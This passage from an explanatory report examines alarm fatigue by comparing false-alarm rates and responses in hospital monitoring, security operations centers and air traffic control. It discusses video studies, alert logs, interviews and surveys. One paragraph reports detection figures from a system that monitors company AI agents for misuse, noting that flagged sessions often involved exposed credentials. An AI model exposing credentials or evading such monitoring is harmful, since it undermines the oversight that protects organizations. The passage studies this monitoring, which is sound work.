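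The evidence behind all these ranges is thin. HospiMedica's *Majority of ICU Patient Alarms Are Clinically Irrelevant* summarizes a 2018 review that found only 12 studies measuring the accuracy or relevance of alarms in working intensive care units. More than half of the heart-rhythm alarms in those studies were inaccurate. The reviewers noted that definitions of "irrelevant" often included inaccurate alarms, so one can't simply add the percentages of inaccurate and irrelevant alarms.

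Individual hospitals report false alarm rates within the 72 to 99% range. In one intensive care unit at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn, 23% of cardiac monitor alarms were true, according to Health Data Management's *Brooklyn hospital’s ICU plagued by false cardiac monitor alarms*. It is therefore reasonable to say that most intensive care monitor alarms need no treatment, but the evidence doesn't support applying the range to every machine in every ward.

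### 115 million alerts at a supercomputing center

Few SOCs let outsiders count their alerts. Of the 87 core studies of alert screening that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small number had evidence from real operations. The most detailed count is by Yang and colleagues at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. It covers 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020. In that time, one network monitoring tool produced 115,617,526 alerts. The researchers had no access to alerts from the center's other tools, so the true total was higher.

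The volume fell from about 135,000 alerts a day before the gap to about 25,000 afterward. A wave of scanning by a network of hijacked devices had inflated the earlier figure, and the center had since improved its detection rules. It had also installed its automatic blocking router, which handled 45% of the later alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day and shared the alerts equally, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert, so they can't have examined each one separately.

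Yang and colleagues classified only the 14.4 million alerts from the later period:

| Category | How the researchers identified it | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | Matched the addresses and date of a successful attack that the SOC had investigated | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | Blocked by the router, with no known harmless cause | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | Matched rules that the researchers wrote with two SOC analysts | 7,057,012 | 49% |
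| Unknown | Everything else | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% comes almost entirely from the database break-in of November 2021, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true-attack alerts. Two other successful attacks in the period produced 12 alerts and one alert. Without the break-in, the share would have been about one in a million. An attacker who scans hundreds of machines sets off many alerts, but a careful one may set off none, so the percentage depends more on how many alerts each attack triggered than on how often attacks happened. There were three successful attacks in 578 days, or about one every six months.

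Over 90% of the benign triggers came from three sources. Security firms the center had hired to test its defenses set off 2.7 million alerts, most of them while looking for the widespread Log4j software flaw in early 2022. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring tool had failed to record something, rather than warnings of an attack. A further 1.4 million arose because the center hosts websites for outside partners, which looks like a sign of a hijacked server.

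Identifying harmless activity was difficult even with the SOC's help. The address with the most days of apparent attack attempts (573) was a test scanner that a SOC member had set up but not documented. The researchers also found 384 internal addresses that had scanned other machines for no recorded reason. They left these in the unknown category, although some belonged to legitimate scanners run by other departments.

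The number of alerts also depends on how the tool counts them. To save space, it combines many scanning events from one address into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues used connection logs to list each target separately, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. In this longer list, 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts. As in San Francisco, a small part of what was monitored caused much of the load, so a few well-chosen changes might reduce it substantially.

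*ADR* (2026) reports a more recent measurement from a system that monitors AI agents inside a company for misuse. Analysts reviewed the sessions that two automated stages had passed to them and judged 34% to be true positives, most often involving exposed passwords or other credentials. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly by the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false positives, largely long and complicated sessions that the system had escalated as a precaution.

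These alerts were far more often worth reading than those at the supercomputing center, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The AI-agent alerts had already passed through filters. An exposed password also counted as a true positive even if nobody had used it, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only successful attacks as true attacks.

### The two workplaces compared

The table compares these records. Its workload figures are based on three assumptions: a San Francisco nurse has two patients, every baby in the Nairobi unit has a monitor, and the nine SOC members divide the remaining alerts equally every day. The Nairobi unit has about 60 places and an average of 13 nurses per shift.

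| Record | What counts as false | Who judged | Alarms per worker | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues, six rhythm alarms | The rhythm did not occur | Four nurse scientists, from recordings | About 190 audible alarms of all types in 12 hours | 89% |
| Same study, ventricular tachycardia only | The rhythm did not occur or lasted under 30 seconds | Same | Same | 99.7% |
| Masabo and colleagues | The alarm lasted 30 seconds or less | Nobody | About 500 audible alarms in 12 hours | 87%, by duration only |
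| Lawless | The alarm did not change treatment | Staff of the unit | – | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues | Not part of a successful attack | Researchers and SOC analysts | About 1,500 a day | 99.99% |
| Same study | Not malicious | Same | Same | 49–73% |
| *ADR* | Harmless activity | SOC analysts | – | 66% |

If an alarm counts as false whenever it required no response, well over 99% of alarms were false in some records from each workplace, but for different reasons. The San Francisco rhythm alarms were mostly technical mistakes, which better software could prevent. At the supercomputing center, at least 49% of the alerts correctly matched activity that the organization had accepted, so the remedy is to keep better records of what is allowed. This contrast doesn't hold for every kind of alarm, since nearly all the heart-rate alarms in the recordings by Bonafide and colleagues were technically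 valid, yet very few needed a response.

The workload figures need equal caution because a nurse hears each audible alarm as it happens, along with those from neighboring beds, whereas an analyst can sort a list, group similar alerts and dismiss a thousand at once. A SOC member with 1,500 alerts a day may be interrupted less often than a nurse with 190 alarms. The 99.99% figure also doesn't confirm the "99% false positives" that one analyst at a different SOC described to Alahmadi and colleagues.

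### Missed events and human responses

An alarm log does not record dangers that the system missed. Drew and colleagues checked whether alarms were true, but did not look for dangerous rhythms that set off no alarm. Their data therefore give a PPV but no hit rate, and a hospital that used them to raise its alarm limits would not know how many more emergencies it would miss.

Yang and colleagues could partly fill this gap because the SOC wrote a report on every successful attack it discovered, however it found out. Of the 11 such attacks between 2018 and 2022, network alerts revealed seven, account owners reported two, and other people or tools uncovered two. The network alerts tended to miss quiet attacks, such as the theft of a few passwords or meeting notes, and to come after the attacker was inside. Seven out of 11 probably overestimates the hit rate, because attacks that nobody discovered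 aren't counted.

Logs reveal just as little about how people respond. In the database break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11 a.m. The 7:11 time comes from the incident report; the alert log shows only that the alerts kept coming. Neither record explains the delay of almost three and a half hours. The analysts may have been asleep, distrusted the alerts, or had too many to read.

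Staffing may be part of the explanation. In the center's attack reports since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The center operates around the clock but has fewer people on duty at night, so this pattern could arise even if analysts trusted every alert.

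A hospital log has the same limitation. It can show that an alarm stopped, but not whether a nurse treated the patient, someone silenced the alarm from across the room, or the reading returned to normal on its own. Drew and colleagues write that when only one alarm in ten is true, it is "not surprising" that staff ignore alarms. This is an inference, because their study measured the alarms and not how staff responded. Klopfenstein and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue. To find out whether nurses respond differently after many false alarms, researchers have to observe the nurses as well as the monitors.

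## Observed responses of nurses and air traffic controllers

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They mounted up to six small cameras in a child's room, covering the monitor, the patient, and every door and window through which someone could look in. They measured response time from when an alarm sounded at the bedside until the nurse entered the room or looked in.

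### Slower responses after many non-actionable alarms

The researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward were actionable. The researchers timed responses only to potentially critical types of alarm, such as low oxygen or an abnormal heart rate, and only when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

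They then counted the non-actionable alarms that the same child's monitor had given in the previous two hours. They could not do this for alarms in the first two hours of each session, which left 647 alarms to analyze.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
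| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled times come from a regression that estimates how much longer nurses took to respond at each level of exposure. These times triple from the lowest level to the highest in intensive care and double on the ward. In both units, the lowest group differed significantly from the middle and highest groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The study is therefore better evidence that nurses were slower after 30 or more such alarms than that they kept slowing down as the number rose.

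The observed response times follow a less regular pattern than the modelled ones. On the ward, the median after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, lower than in either of the other groups, but nurses took almost an hour or longer to respond to a quarter of these alarms, about 15 in all. Most of those 15 responses took between 58 and 70 minutes. A single long absence could account for much of this, because every alarm that sounds while the nurse is away counts as a separate slow response, even though one visit ends them all.

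Slow responses can also cause high alarm counts. A slipped sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone reattaches it, so the count rises while the nurse is busy elsewhere. Workload and the child's condition could affect response times, but Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for them. They describe their result as consistent with alarm fatigue and call for further study of other explanations.

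Even if the alarms did slow the nurses down, the study can't show whether distrust or overload was the cause, because it counted non-actionable alarms rather than measuring their share of all alarms. About 99% of ward alarms were non-actionable, so a ward nurse who had received 100 alarms had been interrupted more often than one who had received 20, but probably had about the same reason to doubt the next alarm.

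The absolute times may not be typical either. The researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and they filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because they knew they were on camera.

### No such effect in a larger study

Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) followed this up with *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit of the same hospital for 551 hours. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. With more data, the researchers could adjust for several factors at once and found no association between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

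Other factors were associated with large differences in response time. The table shows the times in minutes, as given in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*.

| Factor | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Any other: 10.4 |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 | More: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
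| Child's medical team | Complex care: 5.3 | Other: 11.1 |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 | No: 10.7 |
| Family in the room | No: 6.3 | Yes: 11.7 |

Nurses also became a little slower with each hour of their shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

For general wards, the larger study deserves more weight than the 2015 one because it had more than twice the footage and adjusted for the nurse's workload. Some of its findings suggest how the earlier result could have arisen without alarm fatigue. For instance, if children are more active when their parents visit, they will set off more movement alarms when nurses are slower to come. But the larger study did not include intensive care, where response times had risen most steadily, and 38 nurses may be too few to detect a small effect.

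Bonafide and colleagues suggest that long-term exposure to false alarms may matter more than the previous two hours, which could explain the absence of a short-term effect. The filmed children averaged 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with two such patients would receive about 10,000 alarms in 20 twelve-hour shifts. If 1% of those had been actionable, another 80 false alarms, about two hours' worth, would lower the nurse's estimate of the actionable share only from 1.00% to 0.99%. An experienced nurse might therefore distrust every alarm equally, whether the last two hours were noisy or quiet.

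First-year nurses' faster responses fit this explanation, but new nurses may also hurry because they can't yet tell which alarms are harmless, or because they are more afraid of making a mistake. Researchers would have to follow the same nurses for several years, or compare similar units with different shares of false alarms, to find out whether exposure itself slows nurses down.

### Alarm numbers and response times elsewhere

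Voepel-Lewis, Parker and colleagues (2013) had found a link similar to the 2015 study's among adults recovering from orthopedic surgery (*Pulse oximetry desaturation alarms on a general postoperative adult unit*). According to Bonafide and colleagues' summary, nurses took significantly longer to respond to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms. This comparison between patients has the same weakness as the Philadelphia one, because a patient whose oxygen dips harmlessly many times a night will have more alarms and less need of a prompt visit.

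In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time until someone confirmed an alarm on the monitor was 11 seconds for severe problems, such as a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for milder ones.

Staff responded to alarms more slowly in hours with more alarms, especially to mild ones. Responses to severe alarms were one second slower for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and responses to mild alarms were one second slower for about every five. Technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode, rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to about 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship holds over that range, the extra 250 alarms would add about two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and about 50 seconds to the response to a mild one.

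Overload would produce this pattern if staff deal with the most serious alarms first, but distrust could also produce it if staff doubt only the mild alarms. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were false and did not measure how many each nurse received. Confirming an alarm shows only that someone pressed a button, which is weaker evidence of attention than a visit recorded on video.

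### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

In a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, each baby has a private room, so a nurse in the corridor often can't see the patient. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) photographed the doorways of 10 premature babies' rooms every five seconds for 2,369 hours. They counted a response if a nurse entered within 90 seconds of a critical alarm.

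Nurses who were out of the room when an alarm sounded responded within two minutes for 26% of alarms, and their median time for those was 55 seconds. For the other 74%, a nurse responded later or nobody did. Speed may have made little difference in most cases, because most alarms ended before a nurse could have reached the room. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and the median slow-heart-rate alarm lasted six.

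Compared with low oxygen alarms, the odds that the nurses responded were 47% higher for slow heart rate alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Each additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted raised the odds by 15%. Unexplained differences between the babies accounted for 30% of the variation in responses.

Joshi and colleagues attribute much of that variation to illness. Based on their figures for each baby, nurses answered about 48% of out-of-room alarms from a baby with a blood infection, but about 17% from each of two babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips. Illness doesn't explain all of the variation, since nurses also answered about 41% for a baby whose stay was uneventful until the last 12 hours.

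The number of alarms was a poor predictor of how often nurses responded. The monitor that alarmed least often, with 75 alarms in 126 hours, had the lowest response rate, about 10%. One of the two that alarmed most often gave 1,284 alarms in 239 hours, and nurses answered about 28% of those that sounded while they were out of the room. Ten babies are too few to rule out an effect of alarm numbers, but the cry-wolf effect alone would not produce this order.

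Some nurses who appeared not to respond were probably checking on the baby from a distance. In a questionnaire, the unit's nurses said they looked at their handheld device as soon as a critical alarm arrived, then checked the baby's traces on another bed's monitor or at the central station. Only 23% said they went straight to the room. A nurse who studied the trace and decided the baby was recovering would count as not having responded.

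At an American children's hospital, observers shadowed nine nurses on a general ward and asked them to think aloud as they decided whether to respond to alarms. The nurses noticed 45 alarms while they were outside the patient's room and went in for 15 of them. When they didn't go in, they most often said that the alarm had been brief or that something else reassured them: they had just examined the child, a colleague was in the room, or a parent was there and would call if anything was wrong.

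The last reason helps explain why nurses in Philadelphia took almost twice as long to respond when family members were present. The nurse relies on a parent to recognize, for example, that the child has kicked off a sensor. This is not very safe unless someone has told the parents what to look for and that the nurse is depending on them. A significant number of the Dutch nurses, however, said they came faster when parents were in the room. The hospitals may really differ, or what nurses report may differ from what cameras record.

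The shadowed nurses did not mention most alarms. Observers recorded 175 responses in sessions with 483 monitor alarms. The nurses may have silently dismissed the others or may never have heard them. Twice, a nurse remarked that she could not hear her other patients' monitors from inside one patient's room. An unheard alarm will look like alarm fatigue in a response log, but making alarms more trustworthy would not help nurses hear them.

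Thinking aloud probably also made the nurses more deliberate than usual. Their explanations are good evidence that ignoring an alarm can be a reasoned decision, but weaker evidence that it usually is.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also work with an alarm that is often false. Software projects the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert when two are about to come closer than the rules allow. The controller can then tell one of the pilots to turn, climb or descend.

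In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 495 conflict alerts from American centers that handle aircraft between airports. They used the radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft changed course in response. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centers.

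The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, by Wickens and colleagues, examined 497 alerts from five air traffic control centers. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centers with more false alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or took longer to respond. They also found that aircraft came too close no more often at these centers.

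Centers with a higher share of false alerts will have more non-responses even if every controller behaves identically. Suppose that controllers everywhere act on 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. They will leave 37% of all alerts unanswered at a center where 28% are false, and 55% at a center where 58% are false. A manager who saw only those totals might diagnose alarm fatigue at the second center, although its controllers respond to true alerts just as often.

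This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect at these centers, but it provides little evidence about less reliable alarms. At the center with the highest share of false alarms, 42% of alerts were true. This result is consistent with the laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true. A modest effect would also be hard to detect with false-alarm shares from only five centers.

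Controllers have an advantage over a nurse in a corridor because they can see the aircraft before, during and after an alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared automation data with recordings of controllers' radio calls. When controllers responded to a potential conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. The alert then concerned a problem they had already dealt with, as when a pilot had begun a turn that the software had not yet detected.

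Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route conflict alerts in that study. About half of the aircraft in these alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace, which may fly close together on purpose. Almost a third of en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for an instruction to have had any effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of all conflict alerts, including those near airports, gave controllers no useful information. This estimate is much higher than the 45% in the radar study because it includes correct but unnecessary alerts.

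Estimates of this kind can be circular. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the nuisance rate for en route conflict alerts at 62%, exactly the share that received no response. If researchers count an alert as a nuisance because nobody answered it, they can't use the figure to show that controllers ignored only nuisances. Operational records provide a better test. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the full sample led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close.

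Even with no failures in 1,573 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 500. Federal officials commissioned the study partly because accident investigators had identified 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers either did not notice an alert or did not act properly on it. Controllers can respond sensibly to nearly all alerts and still mishandle a few with disastrous results, and a sample of ordinary traffic is unlikely to include one of those cases.

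The controllers probably coped in large part because they could look at the radar screen. This resembles the quick cross-check that nearly removed the cry-wolf effect in the chemical plant experiments. In support of this explanation, Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers complied less with the alert and relied more on the system to warn them.

When alerts are very unreliable, controllers may switch them off. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, or 99.4% (the paper misprints this as 99.99%). In most cases, the system had combined an aircraft's radar and satellite-based positions badly and treated it as two aircraft.

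Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analyzed these alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they simply inhibited them. The controllers blamed the high frequency of the alerts, but the whole airspace produced only about one a day, so distrust is a more likely reason than overload. No incidents followed, perhaps because the controllers had other alerts that worked properly and warned them of conflicts earlier. The sample included only two true alerts, so Diack and colleagues could not tell whether inhibiting these alerts was dangerous.

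### Distrust, overload and sensible selection

Answering every alarm immediately is not a fair standard for nurses. In the larger Philadelphia study, a nurse with two patients like those filmed would have received an alarm about every 85 seconds. If each visit took two minutes, the nurse could not have kept up even by doing nothing else, and would have found something that needed action on about one visit in 235. A slow response to a harmless alarm is not in itself a failure, and the nurse may have been attending to another child.

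Some of the delay is clearly related to workload. Nurses with one patient responded about three times as fast as those with more, a larger difference than for any other factor in the study except the type of alarm. Part of that difference may arise because hospitals tend to assign a nurse to a single patient when that patient is very sick. The slowing over a shift looks like tiredness, but by the eighth hour nurses also know their patients better and may have good reason to ignore more of their alarms.

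Evidence of distrust is harder to isolate. Nurses came about twice as fast to children who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. This may be because a true alarm restores belief in the monitor, or because nurses keep a closer watch on sicker children. The researchers' theory, quoted in Healio, is that nurses use such cues to judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. If so, distrust is hard to separate from good judgment, because a nurse who has correctly learned that most alarms are harmless should hurry less.

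In the 2017 study, nurses usually still came when it mattered, responding to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide said in HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* (2017) that the nurses' intuition had been correct, and none of the 100 children was harmed by a delay. Marjorie Funk, a professor of nursing at Yale, pointed out in the same article that alarms for serious events sound different, and that nurses can finish what they are doing before they answer the others.

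This is the best evidence for sensible selection, but there were at most 50 such alarms, and an average can conceal a few long waits. The definition of an actionable alarm may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. A nurse who arrives quickly may treat a problem that might have resolved, and counted as non-actionable, if the nurse had arrived later. The researchers tried to prevent this by including alarms that should have led to action, but they had to judge from video what a nurse would have found.

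Nurses who use what they know about a patient to decide which alarms to answer are also most likely to be wrong when a child who seems well suddenly deteriorates. In the 2015 study, the text messages to nurses' phones did not include the reason for an alarm, so a nurse out of earshot had little information besides the child's history. In 2017, the researchers called the response times slow and warned that a delay could be catastrophic if an alarm signaled an approaching cardiac arrest.

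Such cases are too rare for video studies of this size. The Philadelphia cameras recorded one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of film, and few of those alarms can have signaled something both dangerous and unexpected. Joshi and colleagues cite more than $300 to record and analyze each hour of video. A study with 1,000 actionable alarms would need about 11,000 hours of film, which would cost over $3 million at that rate.

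## Interviews and surveys of security analysts and nurses

Interviews and surveys cost far less than filming people as they handle alarms, and they can reveal reasons for people's behavior that video can't. Much of the evidence on alert fatigue in SOCs comes from them. However, two academic interview studies seem to disagree about whether false positives are a serious problem for analysts.

### The source of the "99%"

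Alahmadi and colleagues began with an online survey of 20 practitioners, mainly to find topics for their interviews. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, but only six thought such systems inadequate for detecting attacks, and seven thought the opposite. Ten respondents estimated how many of the alerts they processed were legitimate, and their answers included one in 100 and 50 in 200.

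The researchers then held interviews of about an hour with 21 people from seven SOCs, five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India. They asked, among other things, whether the SOCs' tools detected false positive events and, if so, what proportion of events these were. The 99% figure came from a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other organizations' networks, who added, "we still have to look at them." The most quoted figure on alert fatigue therefore comes from someone who described having to examine every alarm, not habitually ignoring them. Nobody measured whether the analyst's colleagues did examine every alarm.

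The claim that most of these false positives are benign triggers rests largely on a statement by an incident responder at the Bulgarian SOC that benign triggers were usually very common, and on examples from a manager at another British SOC. The claim is plausible, and benign triggers were also the largest category in the supercomputing center's alert records, but nobody classified the alarms behind the 99% figure.

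### How analysts validate an alarm

The interviewees said that investigating an alert depends heavily on knowing what is normal. An analyst starts with the tools they trust, asks whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the affected machine, and looks for a harmless explanation. Often, no detection rule could contain that explanation. One SOC saw a flood of network diagnostic messages that even the networking team couldn't explain. They came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company, then discovered that the customer had just bought the company. One analyst learned to look up customers' working hours after a network that went quiet on Fridays turned out to belong to an organization with a different working week.

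This helps explain why benign triggers are so common. People who write general-purpose rules know what an attack looks like, but not what each organization has bought, installed or decided to tolerate.

Firms that monitor other companies' networks have a harder time working out whether an alarm is real, because they see only the logs that a customer chooses to share, and some government customers classify their network diagrams. They also have a commercial reason to pass on doubtful alarms. An engineer at one such firm said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raised many to be safe. This protects analysts from blame for missing a threat, but it passes false alarms on to the customer.

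Analysts' trust depended on more than how often an alarm was right. The Bulgarian responder had little respect for tools that gave no reason for an alert. Another analyst said that without the data that had matched the rule, it was impossible to confirm whether anything bad had happened. Encryption can hide that data even when the tool records it. Interviewees did respect alarms they had designed themselves by combining several sources.

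An explanation makes an alarm easier to check. An analyst may therefore be right to check a well-explained alarm and ignore an unexplained one, even if both kinds are false equally often.

From these complaints, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties that a useful alarm should have:

- **Reliable:** the system distinguishes its own errors from benign triggers and learns from analysts' corrections.
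- **Explainable:** it gives reasons that an analyst can judge without being an expert in machine learning.
- **Analytical:** it helps analysts pursue their own questions, for example by letting them query linked information about a threat.
- **Contextual:** it takes account of the organization's machines, business and working hours.
- **Transferable:** it can adapt to a new organization's network.

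The list is the researchers' interpretation, and the analysts did not vote on it. The study did not test whether analysts respond faster or more accurately to alarms with these properties.

### Why other analysts were less troubled

For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from industries including airlines, education and finance. They asked, "Are there too many false positives in your organization's SOC systems?" Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's table lists one analyst and two managers who named a high false positive rate as a problem, although its introduction says that none of the interviewees considered false positives a major issue. Far more of them, 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, complained that the SOC couldn't see every device on its network.

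The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because false positives can be frequent without being a major problem. Respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey seem to have agreed, since most reported frequent false positives but few called their detection systems inadequate.

Tuning probably accounts for some of the difference. Kokulu and colleagues' participants all corrected false positives by hand as they found them, and one manager said the SOC had "a pretty good cycle for tuning." A team that quickly fixes its noisiest rules may be satisfied with tools that would overwhelm another team.

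The kind of SOC may matter too. Thirteen of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 participants worked in internal SOCs, where it is easier to find out what a strange connection is for, while ten of the 21 people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for outside providers. Kokulu and colleagues' larger share of managers is a less likely explanation, since managers named false positives at least as often as analysts did, although only two managers and one analyst named them, too few to compare properly. Managers who referred the researchers to an analyst also chose which one, which may have introduced a subtler bias.

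Participants in the study by Kokulu and colleagues also raised related problems outside the question about false positives, so counting only the answers to that question would miss them. One analyst said automation should not be fully trusted "because of false positives." One manager named burnout as a problem, and another named the repetitiveness of the work. Five participants complained of large volumes of irrelevant threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers and attacks seen elsewhere.

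### Ignoring, closing and muting alerts

Practitioners describe several reasons for not investigating an alert. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that when a badly written rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review all its alerts. This describes overload, although the analyst may well distrust the rule too. Others choose which alerts to look at first. In the survey, 58% of respondents said they processed alerts based on their knowledge of normal network activity, and 47% based on the severity rating.

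Practitioners know that muting a rule is risky, because it removes all of the rule's alerts. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real attacks. The SOC at the company that sells "drop table" furniture, for example, can't mute the rule that each sale triggers, because the same rule detects real attacks on databases.

An organization can also decide in advance to ignore low-severity alerts. *Alert fatigue is costing you*, a blog post from the security vendor Intezer, describes SOCs that close most alerts automatically and investigate only those that look important. Companies that sell monitoring as a service write this policy into their contracts.

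An "ignored" alert may therefore be one that nobody opened because the team ran out of time, which is a sign of overload. It may be one that a policy closed automatically, which may be sensible or dangerous but doesn't depend on how tired or distrustful an analyst is that day. Or it may be one that an analyst dismissed at a glance, which could be the cry-wolf effect or an expert recognizing a familiar false alarm.

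These interviews and surveys all rely on people's own accounts of what they do. Records of their actual behavior are much rarer. The supercomputing center's alert log, for example, doesn't show which alerts the staff dealt with in groups and which they never looked at.

### What industry surveys asked

Security companies and training organizations publish much larger surveys than either academic team, but the results depend so much on the question asked that the size is less of an advantage than it seems.

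*SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports the answers of about 300 people. SANS, which trains security staff, published the survey, and the security company Rapid7 sponsored it. Respondents could select any number of main challenges in detecting threats, and 73% included false positives, up from 64% a year earlier.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 practitioners and, in a separate module, a group of security leaders (69, according to SANS Institute's summary of the survey). The leaders had to name the single biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC. At most 14% chose "Too many alerts that we can't look into," which ranked third or lower, while 24% chose a lack of visibility across the organization.

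| Source | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alahmadi and colleagues | 20 practitioners | Do your tools frequently produce false positives? | 70% agreed |
| Kokulu and colleagues | 18 analysts and managers | Are there too many false positives? | 17% named a high rate as a problem |
| Lemon | About 300 security staff | What are your main challenges in detection? (any number) | 73% included false positives |
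| Crowley | 69 security leaders | What is the single biggest barrier? (one only) | At most 14% chose too many alerts |

All four results could be true of the same SOC. Nearly everybody has false positives, so people will tick them when asked for every challenge that applies, but they tend to choose something else when they can pick only one. Even when people can choose several answers, alerts don't always come first. Respondents to *State of Security 2025* (2025), a survey by Splunk, which sells software for SOCs, could name more than one source of inefficiency, and more of them named tool maintenance than problems with alerts.

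Lemon also asked, "How frequently do you encounter false positives in your detection processes?" Twenty percent of respondents chose "very frequently (>80%)" and 42% chose "frequently (41%–80%)". The question does not define the percentages. Respondents could have read them as the share of alerts that are false, or as the share of days or investigations in which a false positive turns up. Only 43% said their organization tracked its false positive rate, so many of the answers were probably based on impressions.

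In the same survey, 35% of respondents selected "high volume of security alerts" as a challenge with cloud systems. In commentary on the survey, Lemon describes this as alert fatigue affecting 35% of respondents, but the question did not cover whether they were tired, slower or less attentive.

The survey also shows how hard it is to infer causes. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who reported very frequent false positives rose from 13% to 20%, and the share whose organizations typically took hours to respond to a confirmed threat rose from 33% to 38%. False positives might have slowed the responses, but Lemon suggests that incidents had become more complex. The published totals don't show whether the organizations with more false positives were the slower ones, so they don't favor either explanation.

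### How many alerts teams say they ignore

Claims that SOCs ignore most of their alerts usually come from surveys paid for by companies that sell detection or investigation software. Vectra AI, one such company, has published several. According to Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, Vectra's 2024 survey of hundreds of security professionals found that SOCs received an average of 3,832 alerts a day and that 62% of these "get ignored." The article does not give the wording of the question.

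Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and other decision-makers. Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren't Boosting Resilience* reports an average of 2,992 alerts a day, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63% went "unaddressed."

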